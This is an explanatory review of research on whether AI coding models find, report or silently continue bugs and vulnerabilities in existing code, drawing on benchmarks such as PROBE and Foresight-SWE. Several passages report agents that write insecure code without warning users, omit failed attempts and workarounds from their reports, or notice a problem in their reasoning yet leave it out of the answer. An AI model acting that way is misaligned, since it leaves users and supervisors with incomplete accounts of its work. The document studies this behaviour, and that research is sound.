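In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find the bugs in whole projects. They took 20 open-source projects as they stood at the start of 2025 and collected 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Each agent saw only the old code. Recall is the share of these bugs that the agent reported, and precision is the share of its reports that matched one of them.

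The best setup, GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning effort, had a recall of 20.8%. To reach that recall, the researchers had to split each project into small groups of files and have the agent review each group separately, with notes on the project. No setup of this kind had a precision above 8.1%. The table shows results for a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Request to GPT-5.6 Luna | Bugs reported | Recall | Precision |
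|---|---|---|---|
| One request per project | 65 | 0.9% | 32.3% |
| Small groups of files, low reasoning effort | 2,027 | 5.3% | 6.5% |
| Small groups of files, medium effort | 2,774 | 7.6% | 7.0% |
| Small groups of files, highest effort | 6,636 | 17.3% | 7.1% |

With a single request per project, Luna reported only 65 bugs across all 20 projects, although it could find far more when the researchers directed it to a few files at a time. Even an explicit request to find bugs doesn't make an agent examine all the code. An agent with another job has even less reason to examine code that the job doesn't depend on.

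More reasoning raised recall mainly by producing more reports, while precision hardly changed. Reasoning effort is a setting on a finished model, so this result doesn't show what reinforcement learning contributed.

The agents also tended to find different kinds of bugs than maintainers fixed. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 18.5% of the agents' reports but only 9.9% of the maintainers' fixes. Code that failed to handle some supported kind of input made up 7.7% of reports and 18.0% of fixes. The short loop in `sum_to` is the kind of local mistake that agents often report, so tests with planted one-line bugs may overstate how well models find the kinds of bugs that maintainers fix.

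Some benchmarks call this kind of search "proactive", which can be misleading. *Active-SWE* (2026) has 1,663 tasks in which agents must find and fix bugs without an issue report, but the agents know they are looking for bugs.

### False alarms

PROBE's precision of under 10% understates how many reports described real bugs. A report counted as correct only if maintainers had fixed that bug within 18 months, and many real bugs stay unfixed for longer. Paina and colleagues estimate that an agent that found exactly the bugs maintainers would fix within five to ten years would reach a precision of only 26–47%. They also had four of the ten models they had tested as bug finders check a sample of the reports by trying to demonstrate each bug. These models confirmed 84% of the sampled reports that matched no maintainer fix. A person who graded some of the same reports agreed with the models in 93%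 of the cases where both reached a verdict.

Other tests have found many more false alarms. When a model reports an off-by-one error in `sum_to`, we can only conclude that it found the bug if it wouldn't report the same error in a correct version, so a fair test needs both versions.

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) used such pairs from HumanEval and two other sets of short programs. They gave five models a description of what each program should do and asked whether the code met it. On HumanEval, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 97.6% of the buggy programs but also 26.2% of the correct ones. When the prompt also asked it to explain and fix any problem, those rates rose to 99.4% and 36.0%. GPT-4o had the same rates as Sonnet with the first prompt, but rejected 73.2% of the correct programs with the longer one.

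Sonnet could clearly tell many good programs from bad ones, but its false alarms would be a serious problem in code that is mostly correct. If 100 of 1,000 functions had a bug, Sonnet, at its first set of rates, would reject about 98 of the buggy functions and 236 of the 900 correct ones. Only 29% of the rejected functions would have a bug.

Specific-sounding explanations can be wrong too. When models rejected correct programs, about 13% of their explanations described an off-by-one or similar error that wasn't there. So a model's claim that the loop in `sum_to` stops too early is better evidence if the researchers also know how often the model makes that claim about a correct loop.

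The wording of a request can make a model flag more code as vulnerable without making it more accurate. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and 435 harmless counterparts. One prompt mentioned the benefits of correctly identifying safe code, and another mentioned the damage a missed vulnerability could cause. With the second prompt, GPT-5.2 flagged 21.5 percentage points more of the vulnerable functions and 21.7 points more of the harmless ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the increases were 13.6 and 18.7 points.

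Compared with a neutral request, the reassuring sentence lowered by about 25 points, on average, the share of vulnerable functions that models caught, while the alarming sentence had almost no effect. A neutral request to decide whether code is "safe or vulnerable" may already make a model about as likely to look for flaws as an explicit warning does.

Telling a model to check for problems can also lead it to identify the wrong problem. *PremiseSQL* (2026) tested models on faulty requests for database queries. Without an instruction to check the request, 81% of the models' failures came from silently filling in missing information. With an explicit instruction, this share fell to 31%, but the share that came from reading too much into limited evidence about the fault rose from 1% to 58%. These percentages are shares of failures, so they don't show how much the instruction reduced failures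 overall.

Training on test results may have a similar effect, since it more than doubled how often Zhan and colleagues' 9-billion-parameter model suggested that correct programs had bugs. A model that reports more real bugs after such training might just be reporting more bugs overall, including false ones.

### Warnings about a user's code

The most direct test of unprompted warnings used older models that were not trained to reason. In *Do LLMs Consider Security?*, Sajadi, Le and colleagues (2025) gave three models 300 questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow. Each question included insecure code but asked about something else. In one, a programmer asked why extra characters appeared at the end of some web addresses. All three models explained why, but none mentioned that the code had turned off the check that a website is genuine.

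People on Stack Overflow had pointed out the security problem in half of the questions. The researchers rewrote the code in the other half, where nobody had, so that the models would be less likely to recognize it from training.

| Model | Warned when Stack Overflow users had mentioned the problem | Warned when they had not, with rewritten code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 17% |
| Llama 3 70B | 28% | 13% |
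| Claude 3 Opus | 22% | 12% |

The models may have seen the original warnings in training, so remembering them could explain part of the difference between the columns. People may also be more likely to comment on obvious flaws, which would be easier for models to find too. The second column is probably a better guide to how the models would handle unfamiliar code.

In a smaller trial with 50 of the questions, adding a short phrase such as "Address security vulnerabilities" made warnings more likely. This suggests the models could find some of the flaws they had not mentioned. But the study can't show whether reasoning training changes this behavior, because it included no reasoning models.

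### Questions about code an agent has just written

Sun and colleagues found that agents built on recent reasoning models often copied memory-safety flaws from existing C and C++ code. The researchers later asked three agents that had written vulnerable code in the insecure projects to "Review the implementation you just wrote. Does it contain any bugs?" and to "Explain why you implemented the code this way." They put each question to an agent in a separate copy of the conversation, so one answer couldn't influence the other.

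The researchers also checked whether the agents had used their final messages to warn users about the flaw, before anyone asked for a review. Two models, one of them Claude Opus 5.5 itself, judged these messages. The table shows the results as shares of vulnerable implementations. Only three of the five agents received the follow-up questions.

| Agent | Identified the flaw when asked to review | Cited similar flawed code when asked to explain | Warned without being asked |
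|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.8% | 78.8% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 | 69.7% | 75.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.2% | 75.0% | 11.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | – | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 0% |

On average, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of reviews and cited existing code with a similar flaw in 76.5% of explanations. The researchers asked about at most 60 implementations per agent, so the differences between agents may be due to chance. The warning rates cover a somewhat larger set of attempts, including those in secure projects. Neither limitation plausibly explains the large gap between the first and last columns.

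The review question prompts suspicion because it directs the agent to a short piece of code, raises the possibility of a bug and gives the agent nothing else to do. The researchers asked this question only about code that had already crashed in their tests, with no secure code as a control, so it is unknown how often the agents would have reported the same flaw in code that didn't have it.

False alarms are less of a concern here than in a yes-or-no test because a review counted only if it identified the specific flaw, such as a missing length check. An agent could still have listed many possible bugs and included the right one by luck, and the researchers don't report how many other bugs the agents mentioned. They could check this by asking the same question about the secure implementations those agents wrote. Even without that check, the result is good evidence that the agents usually knew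 enough to find the flaw when they looked for it.

It is much weaker evidence that they had noticed the flaw while writing the code. An agent may have copied the code without checking it and found the problem only during the review, or it may have noticed the problem earlier and said nothing. The agents' reasoning could help distinguish these cases, but the researchers could read it only for GLM 5.3. They searched it for signs that the model remembered the original project, but don't report searching for signs that it had noticed the flaw.

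*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) made this kind of comparison for models that process both images and text. The researchers checked whether a model identified a problem with a request in its written reasoning and whether it then mentioned the problem in its answer. Strong commercial models sometimes identified a problem but left it out of the answer. Open models showed little or no such gap, so when they didn't mention a problem, they had mostly failed to identify it.

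The agents' explanations also need caution because the agents gave them afterward, with the earlier work still in the conversation, and may have offered a plausible reason instead of the actual cause. The researchers also didn't ask agents to explain secure implementations, which may have followed existing code just as often. The propagation experiment is stronger evidence of copying, because changing only the security of the existing code changed how often the agents wrote vulnerable code.

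Agents may leave out other important information. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) compares agents' reports with the full records of their work, including failed attempts and workarounds. Agents could answer questions about their work but omit the facts that would have prompted a supervisor to ask.

A unit-test reward does not correct this, because a warning that comes with the program has no effect on the reward. It is unknown whether reinforcement learning made warnings rarer or more common.

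### Defects that appear only later

In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents foresee problems that a task description doesn't mention. Their benchmark, Foresight-SWE, contains 212 pairs of changes to real software projects. In each pair, a developer's change worked as intended but introduced a defect, and a later change repaired it. The median time between the two changes was 88 days.

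In one case, a developer changed how the testing tool Pytest recognizes virtual environments, which are folders that hold a project's own copy of Python and its packages. The new check looked for a standard marker file. Environments made with the tool conda didn't have this file, so Pytest began collecting tests from installed packages by mistake. Users reported the problem within 23 days.

The agent receives the project as it was before the first change, with a task description that doesn't reveal the defect. The researchers then run two sets of tests on its work, one for the stated task and one for the later defect.

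The 11 models resolved the stated task in 60.7% of cases on average. In 14.8% of all cases, or about 24% of those resolved, the solution also passed the tests for the later defect. The 14.8% figure differs from the share of defects that agents noticed, because it leaves out agents that avoided the defect but failed the stated task and counts agents that avoided the defect by chance.

The figure also doesn't measure how agents compare with human programmers. The benchmark includes only tasks where the original developer introduced the defect, so those developers would score 0% on it. For the same reason, the agents' failure rate isn't an estimate of how often their ordinary work contains such defects.

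In Foresight-SWE, the defect arises from the change the agent has to make and isn't in the code it receives. Foresight-SWE therefore measures whether an agent avoids making a mistake, not whether it notices one that someone else has already made.

The agents could usually fix these defects once they knew about them. When the researchers gave five of the models the developer's flawed code and a description of the defect, the models repaired it in 91.2% of cases. The same models both resolved the original task and avoided the defect in only 19.9% of cases. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the second figure also requires success on the original task, which was often harder. But even when the models resolved the original task, only about 27% of their solutions avoided the defect. Inability to make the repair therefore can't explain most of the failures.

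Patel and colleagues then tried two ways of encouraging agents to look for unstated problems. One added an instruction to consider edge cases and missing details. The other asked the agent to review its finished work and fix any problems, which Sun and colleagues had suggested might help with copied vulnerabilities.

| Model | Prompt | Resolved the stated task | Also avoided the later defect |
|---|---|---|---|
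| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 84% | 18% |
| | Consider edge cases | 83% | 32% |
| | Review finished work | 70% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 78% | 25% |
| | Consider edge cases | 75% | 33% |
| | Review finished work | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Standard | 60% | 17% |
| | Consider edge cases | 45% | 14% |
| | Review finished work | 57% | 18% |

Telling the two stronger models to consider edge cases helped them avoid more defects and only slightly reduced their success on the original task, so they had missed some defects partly because they hadn't looked for them. With the same instruction, Sonnet 5 avoided fewer defects and resolved fewer of the original tasks. Reviewing finished work helped all three models avoid defects, though it helped Sonnet only slightly, and all three resolved fewer of the stated tasks. In one task from the networking library aiohttp, the instruction to consider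 edge cases led Opus 5 to avoid the later defect, but the model also made extra cleanup changes that broke the feature it was supposed to fix.

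## Does learning to correct one's own reasoning carry over to flawed code by others?

A test reward teaches repair directly when a task contains a bug that the tests catch. It could also teach repair indirectly, because models earn more reward when they catch mistakes in their own reasoning.

Suppose a model has to write `sum_to` from scratch, with no flawed code in the prompt. In all eight samples, it first drafts the loop with `range(1, n)`. In two of them it then tries n = 4, gets 6 instead of 10 and corrects the loop, and only those two pass. Under GRPO, those two each get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six each get −0.58. The check is part of the rewarded text, so training makes it more likely. A model that learned to try small numbers in every loop would find the same mistake in a loop that a programmer wrote.

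Self-correction might not carry over to other people's code, though, because such tasks give a model no practice at questioning it. The model could learn to check its own code but trust the code it is given.

### Mistakes inserted into a model's reasoning

In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested self-correction by stopping seven models after the first 100 tokens of their solutions to mathematics problems. Another model then inserted a mistake, such as a wrong operator or a misplaced decimal point, and the original model continued as if it had written the altered text itself. In one problem, a worker earned 1.2 times the normal rate for overtime, but the altered reasoning used 1.5. Llama 3.3 continued with the wrong rate for a sentence, then noted that the rate was 1.2 and corrected the calculation.

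In a second version, all the models continued from the same flawed starts, written by a different model. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers for the four largest models. GSM8K consists of school-level word problems and MATH-500 of competition problems.

| Model | Reasoning model? | GSM8K: no mistake | Mistake in own text | Mistake in another model's text | MATH-500: no mistake | Mistake in own text | Mistake in another model's text |
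|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 | 91.9 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | Yes | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 | 85.5 | 61.6 | 50.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 | 75.0 | 52.2 | 51.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | No | 95.1 | 41.8 | 39.0 | 85.1 | 54.0 | 53.8 |

R1 recovered best by a wide margin, but it has about nine times as many parameters as Llama or Qwen, so its reasoning training may not be the only cause. QwQ, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, had a clear advantage on GSM8K only when it continued its own text. When it continued another model's text, it did worse than both models without reasoning training. Silver and colleagues noticed that QwQ started its usual self-checking only when the text it continued had a suitable style.

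That weakness may matter less for flawed code in a prompt. A reasoning model reads the code and then starts a new chain of thought in its own style, whereas QwQ had to change approach partway through text it hadn't written.

Recovery was much more common when von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, interrupted nine reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used mathematics, science and logic problems that all nine models had solved, and interrupted each solution at five different points. They tried seven kinds of interruption:

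- two harmless ones, a correct step by another model and a paraphrase of the reasoning so far
- two kinds of noise, random characters and a paragraph from Wikipedia
- three misleading ones, a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact and the start of reasoning about an unrelated topic

The researchers sampled eight continuations each time and counted a recovery if at least five reached the right answer. Most models recovered almost every time. In one comparison, where the interruption came 30% of the way through, the newer QwQ-32B recovered in 99.3% of cases and the smallest model in 65.3%.

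After most interruptions, the models expressed more doubt than usual, often starting with "Wait". The paraphrase removed expressions of doubt from the earlier reasoning, and the models continued in the same confident style, with less doubt than usual. It lowered accuracy more consistently than any other interruption, even though it introduced no mistake. Like the result for QwQ, this suggests that self-correction depends partly on the style of the preceding text.

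QwQ-32B also recovered in 97.1% of cases when it took over from the smallest model. This doesn't necessarily conflict with its predecessor's poor results on another model's text, because here both models wrote in the style of reasoning models and could solve the problems.

The interruption tests included only models with reasoning training, so they can't show what that training added. In a separate test that allows a better comparison, von Recum and colleagues asked models to find the first wrong step in reasoning they hadn't written. The thinking version of Qwen3-30B found 50.8% of the mistakes in word-sorting tasks, compared with 2.8% for the instruction-tuned version, but the two were about equal on arithmetic (76.4% and 76.0%). Reasoning training may therefore help a model find others' mistakes, at least when it is asked to look for them.

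### Teaching self-correction with artificial mistakes

If catching mistakes were one general skill, researchers could perhaps teach it with artificial mistakes. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tried this with three small models on four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. They inserted wrong steps into a fifth of the worked solutions, each followed by a line flagging the mistake and then the correct step. For example, one solution added 9,872 and 86,380 to get 106,252 instead of 96,252. The models trained on flagging and correcting the mistake, but not on writing the wrong step.

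The models learned to catch inserted mistakes, but this did not reliably carry over to natural ones. In Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognized 94% of the inserted mistakes but only 8% of the natural ones, which came from a copy of the model trained only on correct solutions. In multiplication, it recognized 78% of the natural mistakes and corrected 40%. It repeated the original mistake in a quarter of the cases it failed to correct.

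The artificial mistakes were realistic: for at least 95% of the natural multiplication mistakes, the researchers' method could produce the same wrong step within 10,000 tries. Wu and colleagues conclude that the context matters. A model tends to go wrong in particular places, and whatever misled it the first time probably makes the wrong result look right when it checks.

They argue that this helps explain the success of reinforcement learning, which lets a model practice on its own mistakes. But they didn't train any models that way for comparison, so the argument relies on other research. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) partly supports it. On some benchmarks, thinking models recovered from their failures two to three times as often as instruction-tuned ones, but on LogiQA2, a logic test, they recovered less often.

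A programmer's bug is more like an inserted mistake than a natural one, because it doesn't come from the model's own weaknesses. A model that can catch its own mistakes may therefore find other people's easier to catch. Wu and colleagues' results don't test this, since their models had practiced on inserted mistakes from the start.

### Does it matter who made the mistake?

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. Fourteen models without reasoning training corrected the user's mistakes much more often than their own. Tsui measured the gap as a "blind spot":

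$$\text{blind spot}=1-\frac{\text{accuracy after the model's own mistake}}{\text{accuracy after the user's mistake}}$$

A model that reached the right answer after 60% of the user's mistakes but only 21% of its own would have a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The average blind spot was 64.5%, but reasoning models had little or none.

These models could already correct many of the user's mistakes without reasoning training. The training most clearly helped them correct their own mistakes, bringing that ability closer to their ability to correct the user's. A smaller blind spot therefore isn't evidence that a model has become better at correcting the user.

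Models could also reconsider their answers without this training. Adding "Wait" after the model's own mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) found a similar effect in a model still in pre-training. Adding "Wait" after a wrong prediction about a piece of code led the model to reconsider the prediction and identify it as wrong. Reinforcement learning may therefore make models more likely to use an ability they already have.

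In Tsui's test, the user asked a question and then stated a wrong answer to it, which gave models an obvious reason to check the answer. Models have much less reason to check for a mistake when the request is unrelated to it.

Reasoning may also make models less likely to imitate earlier mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many turns and put wrong totals into the chat history. They scored each new addition separately, so an earlier mistake didn't automatically make it wrong. Without thinking, models still made more mistakes when the history contained more of them, and larger models were more affected. This resembles the growing clean–buggy gap in the Codex experiment. The thinking models that Sinha and colleagues tested were not affected, but the task involved only looking up and adding numbers.

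### Tests that used code

The experiments with inserted mistakes above all used mathematics, science or logic problems. The earliest good evidence on code comes from *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), which describes SCoRe, a method developed at Google DeepMind. The model writes an answer, reads an instruction saying that the answer might contain an error, and tries again. For code, an attempt earns a reward only if it passes all the tests.

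Rewarding correct answers was not enough. On mathematics problems, ordinary training on single attempts raised first-attempt accuracy from 52.6% to 61.8%, but accuracy still fell to 59.4% when the model tried to correct its answers. Rewarding second attempts didn't solve this either, because the model learned to write a better first answer and then leave it alone. SCoRe therefore starts with a stage that improves second attempts while keeping first attempts close to the original model's. It then adds a bonus to the second attempt's reward:

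$$\text{bonus}=\alpha\,(r_2-r_1)$$

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the rewards for the two attempts and α is a positive constant. The model receives a bonus of α for turning a failing program into a passing one and a penalty of α for breaking a working program.

The next table compares SCoRe with the starting model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, and with a version trained to imitate pairs of wrong and corrected answers. The last column shows how often each version repaired programs written by PaLM 2, an older Google model. All figures are percentages.

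| Training | HumanEval, first attempt | HumanEval, second attempt | PaLM 2's programs repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7 | 56.7 | 47.3 |
| Imitating corrections | 56.1 | 54.3 | 59.8 |
| SCoRe | 52.4 | 64.6 | 60.6 |

SCoRe taught the model to correct its own programs, and the model also got better at repairing programs written by PaLM 2. But the imitation method improved repair of PaLM 2's programs almost as much without teaching self-correction. The two skills can evidently develop separately, so the last column isn't clear evidence that learning self-correction improved repair. The model was also told to look for errors, and PaLM 2's programs were solutions to problems from the same collection that SCoRe trained on.

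Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, tested something closer to the indirect route. They interrupted reasoning models with part of the model's own reasoning about a different question, then checked whether it returned to the original problem. Two of the models, DeepScaleR and DeepMath, came from further reinforcement learning on the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, using mathematics problems. On questions that all the tested models could normally solve, they recovered more often than the model they started from, even on code:

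| Model | Recovered on mathematics | Recovered on code |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60.6% | 40.6% |
| DeepScaleR | 82.4% | 65.1% |
| DeepMath | 88.0% | 74.6% |

Li and Goyal also ran a controlled experiment on two other small models. GRPO on mathematics problems raised recovery on mathematics by 15.3–28.9%, after further imitation of correct solutions had stopped helping. They suggest that reinforcement learning helps because it exposes the model to failed reasoning and rewards recovery.

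These results are good evidence that rewards for correct answers can teach a model to abandon a wrong line of thought, and that this can carry over from mathematics to code. But recognizing that a passage belongs to a different question is much easier than noticing that a loop stops one number short. Greater ability also didn't guarantee recovery, since QwQ-32B had the highest average score on the code benchmarks but recovered only 47.9% of the time.

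*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) reports that large reasoning models were almost perfect at identifying irrelevant thoughts but often failed to recover when researchers inserted the same thoughts into their reasoning.

In other studies, models work with code but are told when they have failed. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026) describes a model that solves mathematics problems by writing and running short programs. The model often recovered after several programs had crashed, although its initial training examples contained no crashes. The researchers credit part of this recovery to reinforcement learning. Jaiswal and colleagues showed models a failing test in each of up to five rounds of repair. Most successful repairs of the original programs came in the first two rounds. When the models had first made the code worse by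 following false diagnoses, most of the programs were still broken after five more rounds.

No published study appears to have tested a model on partial programs with planted bugs both before and after training that improved its self-correction. The DeepSeek-R1 run in *LLMs are Bug Replicators* doesn't fill this gap because it had no planted bugs.

### Training with mistakes in the prompt

*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) provides the evidence most unfavorable to the indirect route. When GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were first shown wrong solutions to programming problems, either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier answer, their performance fell by about 40%. The model itself often made the same mistakes on those problems, so the wrong solutions may have been especially hard for it to reject.

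The researchers then trained small models with reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions. Ordinary training, which rewarded correct answers, did not stop the models from following wrong answers in the prompt. Models trained on prompts that contained wrong answers did 43–60% better on such prompts than models given ordinary training, including on kinds of questions they hadn't trained on.

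Multiple-choice questions may give a model little practice in catching mistakes in long reasoning, so this doesn't rule out an indirect benefit from harder coding tasks. But it suggests that developers shouldn't rely on that benefit, and it strengthens the case for training on tasks whose code has unmentioned bugs.

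## How can a changed disposition be told apart from greater ability?

A stronger model may write fewer bugs in every condition without being any less inclined to follow flawed code. Suppose an older model writes `return total` under the short loop in `sum_to` and a newer one repairs the loop. The newer model may be more inclined to correct code it was given, or it may be better at seeing that the loop stops too early. Greater ability would help only with flaws the older model couldn't find, so repairs of flaws it could find but usually left alone would suggest a changed disposition.

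### Able to do better, but not doing it

In 2021, Chen and colleagues relied on this distinction to argue that Codex was misaligned and not merely weak. By their criterion, a model is misaligned if it can produce the output the user wants, and can tell which output that is, but produces a worse one. They considered a model capable of something if a different prompt, a little extra training or a direct change to its internals brought out the hidden ability, or if the model succeeded at another task that requires the same ability.

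"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" gives good evidence that Codex could write better code than it did after buggy examples, because it did so after sound ones. The evidence that Codex could tell what the user wanted is weaker. The researchers put an instruction to write correct code in the prompt and assumed that a little training would teach Codex to recognize such an instruction, but they didn't do that training.

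Buggy examples might also have confused Codex, since a model may do worse when a prompt looks unlike anything in its training data. Codex would then be unable to write good code after such a prompt, so it wouldn't meet the criterion. Chen and colleagues replied that poor code is common on GitHub and that they had chosen everyday mistakes, such as off-by-one errors and one-character typos.

The reply is reasonable but incomplete, because three neatly documented functions in a row, each with a subtle bug, may be rare even if each bug is common. A control prompt could test for confusion by using correct code that is equally unusual, for example because of odd variable names. If success fell as much after that prompt, confusion would be the better explanation. The type of mistake is also evidence, since a confused model should make many kinds of mistakes, whereas one that follows its context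 should repeat those it has seen. The agents that became vulnerable mainly to the same attacks as the neighboring code appear to have followed their context.

### Two simple measures and their limits

Researchers can compare a model's success with sound and with flawed context by subtracting, which gives the clean–buggy gap, or by dividing:

$$\text{gap}=s_{\text{clean}}-s_{\text{buggy}}\qquad\qquad\text{ratio}=\frac{s_{\text{buggy}}}{s_{\text{clean}}}$$

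Sun and colleagues measured the same kind of gap between secure and insecure projects. Only the surrounding code differed, so the gap is good evidence that context influences the code each agent writes, but it is harder to compare the gaps of two models.

Suppose an earlier model solves 50% of tasks with sound context and 5% with flawed context, and a later model solves 95% and 60%. The gap shrinks from 45 to 35 points, and the ratio rises from 0.10 to 0.63. By both measures, flawed context harms the later model less. But neither measure shows whether the earlier model failed to find the flaws or could find them and imitated them anyway.

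The gap also depends on how often a model succeeds to begin with, as with the Codex models. The ratio corrects for this, but it can rise just because a model gets better at finding flaws. The two measures can also give opposite results, as they did for the CodeGen models.

Rewriting causes another problem, because a model that can solve the tasks from their descriptions could score well when given flawed code without ever examining it.

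### Counting only flaws the model can find

A better measure uses only tasks where the model has shown the relevant abilities. Let *S* be the tasks it solves when the context is sound, *I* the tasks where it identifies the planted bug when asked, and *C* the tasks where it continues the bug when nobody mentions it. Then:

$$\text{continuation rate}=\frac{|S\cap I\cap C|}{|S\cap I|}$$

The next table applies this to the invented example, with 200 tasks. It shows two possible versions of the earlier model, A and B, which both solve 100 clean tasks and 10 flawed ones. For simplicity, the models solve a flawed task only if they can identify the bug, and they always succeed when they don't continue the bug.

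| Model | Solves with sound context | Of those, identifies the bug when asked | Of those, continues it unprompted | Continuation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model, version A | 100 | 15 | 5 | 33% |
| Earlier model, version B | 100 | 90 | 80 | 89% |
| Later model | 190 | 180 | 60 | 33% |

If the earlier model was version A, the later one is no less inclined to continue a bug it can identify, but it can identify many more bugs. If the earlier model was version B, the disposition has changed a great deal. The gap and the ratio are the same in both cases.

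Version A's rate is based on only 15 tasks, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 58%. The later model's 180 tasks include harder ones, so the fairest comparison uses only tasks that qualify for both models. Researchers should also ask the model about correct versions of the same code, to rule out false alarms, and let it change the faulty line, so that the rate doesn't partly measure the effect of the format.

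A model with a high continuation rate may never have looked for the bugs. If the programmer doesn't know about the bug, the model's failure to look is part of the disposition that matters, though it might need a different remedy.

Existing studies come close to measuring a continuation rate, but none does. Sun and colleagues found that agents could identify about 70% of the flaws they had copied, but asked only about failed attempts. Calculating the rate would also require showing the agents the flawed code from tasks where they had avoided copying it.

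### What a change of prompt can reveal

If one added sentence makes a model repair a bug it would otherwise continue, the model must already have been able to repair it. Prompting is an easy way to find such hidden abilities, and the results count as evidence under the Codex criterion. The security reminder that made agents add missing length checks is one example.

Zhu and colleagues found that their request to keep the original code still helped when they reworded it, so the benefit didn't depend on one particular phrase. They suggest that the request leads the models to repair code in a different way, one they were already capable of.

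A prompt can give away information about the bug. "Be careful with existing code" hints that the code may be faulty, and "there is a bug in the loop" tells the model roughly where to look. Researchers could test a model first with no hint, then with a general request for care, and finally with the exact line. A model that improves after the general request probably had the ability and wasn't using it. One that improves only when told the line probably couldn't find the bug.

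If a prompt fails to make a model repair flawed code, the model may still be able to, since another wording might have worked. If the prompt succeeds, it may only have made the model edit everything more readily, so it also needs testing on sound code. Prompting also can't show where a model's default behavior came from, because two models may respond identically to a request for care even if one learned its default from published code and the other from test rewards.

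### What turning reasoning on and off can reveal

Some models have a switch that turns the written chain of thought on or off without changing the weights. Both modes therefore share pretraining data, instruction tuning and memorized code, which avoids most of the problems of comparing two different models.

*Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (Huang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) used this switch in Qwen3-32B and ran every task five times. Reasoning raised the success rate from 71.1% to 76.5% on HumanEval Pro, a harder benchmark based on HumanEval. On 328 real Python bugs, where the model saw the faulty code and failing tests, reasoning raised the rate from 3.5% to 7.9%. A second set of programming problems showed no significant gain (68.1% to 69.5%), although the model typically wrote more than 2,000 tokens of reasoning per task.

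When fixing bugs, models spent most of their reasoning on locating the fault and planning the repair. When writing new code, they mostly chose an approach and checked it. So their reasoning includes a search for faults when the request calls for one. Nobody seems to have used this switch to test whether they also search for faults when asked to add a function next to faulty code.

If reasoning did reduce continued bugs in that situation, the cause could be greater ability, because extra computation can reveal a bug the model would otherwise miss. Or reasoning could give the model more occasions to question the code. Calculating the continuation rate separately for each mode would help distinguish these explanations.

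The switch can't show what reinforcement learning contributed, because the weights already include that training even when reasoning is off.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability or reliability?

A related dispute concerns what reinforcement learning does to problem-solving in general. The evidence comes mostly from pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, this is:

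$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Success within many attempts therefore indicates whether a model can solve a problem at all, while pass@1 indicates how reliably it does so.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that trained models solved more problems than their starting models when given one attempt, but fewer when given many. In one run on mathematics, the share of new problems solved in a single attempt rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. The researchers concluded that the training made models better at finding solutions they could already reach and didn't add new ones.

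Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern in two code models, CodeR1 and DeepCoder, whose starting models had already been instruction-tuned or trained on a reasoning model's answers. In one stretch of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, CodeR1's starting model solved 23 and CodeR1 solved 20, 19 of which its starting model had also solved. They consider code a good test because a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck. Weak tests undermine this argument a little, because a model given hundreds of attempts is credited with solving a problem if even one wrong program passes.

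The most direct reply on code came from *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), which describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained with rewards first on mathematics and then on code. On a later set of LiveCodeBench problems, it stayed about 10% ahead of its starting model as the number of attempts rose from one to 1,024. It also solved 23 problems in that set that the starting model had failed in 64 attempts. Its successor, *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), began from a stronger model and still solved more than ten additional problems in each of two LiveCodeBench sets.

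In another reply, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argued that pass@k counts correct answers even when the reasoning behind them is faulty. When they counted only answers with correct reasoning, as judged by another model, the trained model outperformed the starting model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. But these were mathematics problems, where luck is more likely to produce a correct final answer than it is to produce a working program. Yue and colleagues had also checked some of the hardest problems by hand and found correct reasoning for most of those the starting model solved.

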